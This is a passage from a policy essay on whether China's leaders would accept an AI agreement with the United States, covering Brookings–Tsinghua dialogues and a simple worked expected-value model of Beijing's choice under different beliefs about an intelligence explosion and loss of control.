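Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, sees an opportunity in this coverage. Chinese academics and journalists help shape regulation, so ideas about losing control of AI could reach officials through them. Chinese and American experts may also need less time to explain the basic risks to each other. But readership among technology enthusiasts is weak evidence about the Politburo. If officials read versions that omit the race, they may learn about the danger without learning why Americans expect China to want a deal.

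### The missing Chinese scenarios

Chinese institutions have published few, if any, dated scenarios or wargames about an AI agreement. Western writers and players have therefore decided how China's leaders behave in most of the published ones, including the AI Futures Project's "Optimal China" session, where the Chinese government is unusually cautious.

The nearest substitute is a series of private talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). They have held 14 rounds on AI and security since October 2019 and published three reports on what each side means by basic terms. An agreement on "loss of control" would need such a glossary if Chinese officials use the phrase for political control as well as for rogue AI. A Chinese team could also write its own account of how Beijing would respond to the offer in *AI 2040*. American readers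 would then learn which terms of the offer the team rejected and whether it thought China was losing.

### What would make Beijing want a deal

Kokotajlo concedes that China's leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side. He expects them to refuse a deal as long as both are true. He thinks they may change their minds after more incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, or once they realise that America's advantage in compute will keep it ahead until superintelligence arrives. Friedman objects that this treats disagreement as ignorance. Chinese leaders might understand the argument and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under foreign inspection.

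Some invented numbers show how much depends on these beliefs. Suppose Beijing values winning the AI race at 100 points, an enforced tie at 50 and losing at 0. It gives itself a 60% chance of winning if AI develops gradually, but only 20% if there is an intelligence explosion in the next few years. If it thinks an explosion has a 10% chance, refusing a deal is worth

0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56,

which is better than a tie. It should accept a tie only if it puts the chance of an explosion above 25%. The table adds a cost of 10 points for intrusive inspections and a gain of 15 for the end of export controls.

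| Terms | Value to China | Chance of an explosion above which China accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A tie | 50 | 25% |
| A tie with intrusive inspections | 40 | 50% |
| The same, with export controls lifted | 55 | 12.5% |

A government that doesn't believe in an intelligence explosion would refuse all three. This is a serious problem for *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, where China seeks or accepts a deal largely because it expects to lose. Aschenbrenner's plan has a similar problem, because Beijing won't give up in response to an American lead unless it believes the lead is decisive.

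Fear of losing control could have the same effect as the missing belief. If Beijing thought that racing carried a 20% chance of a disaster that left both countries with nothing, refusing would be worth 48 points even without an explosion, slightly less than a plain tie. So if Xi's remark in July used losing control in the sense AI safety researchers do, it matters more to the prospects for a deal than any estimate of the American lead.

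Lifting export controls would make a deal more attractive to Beijing but less attractive to Washington, which would give up part of its lead. *AI 2040* already includes much of this loss, since it gives China a much larger share of the world's compute. In a smaller deal, Washington might start by removing a few names from the entity list in return for a first exchange of inspectors, and neither side would give up much. If Washington instead trades chips for tariff cuts or farm purchases, it will have less to offer when it wants inspectors in Chinese data centres.
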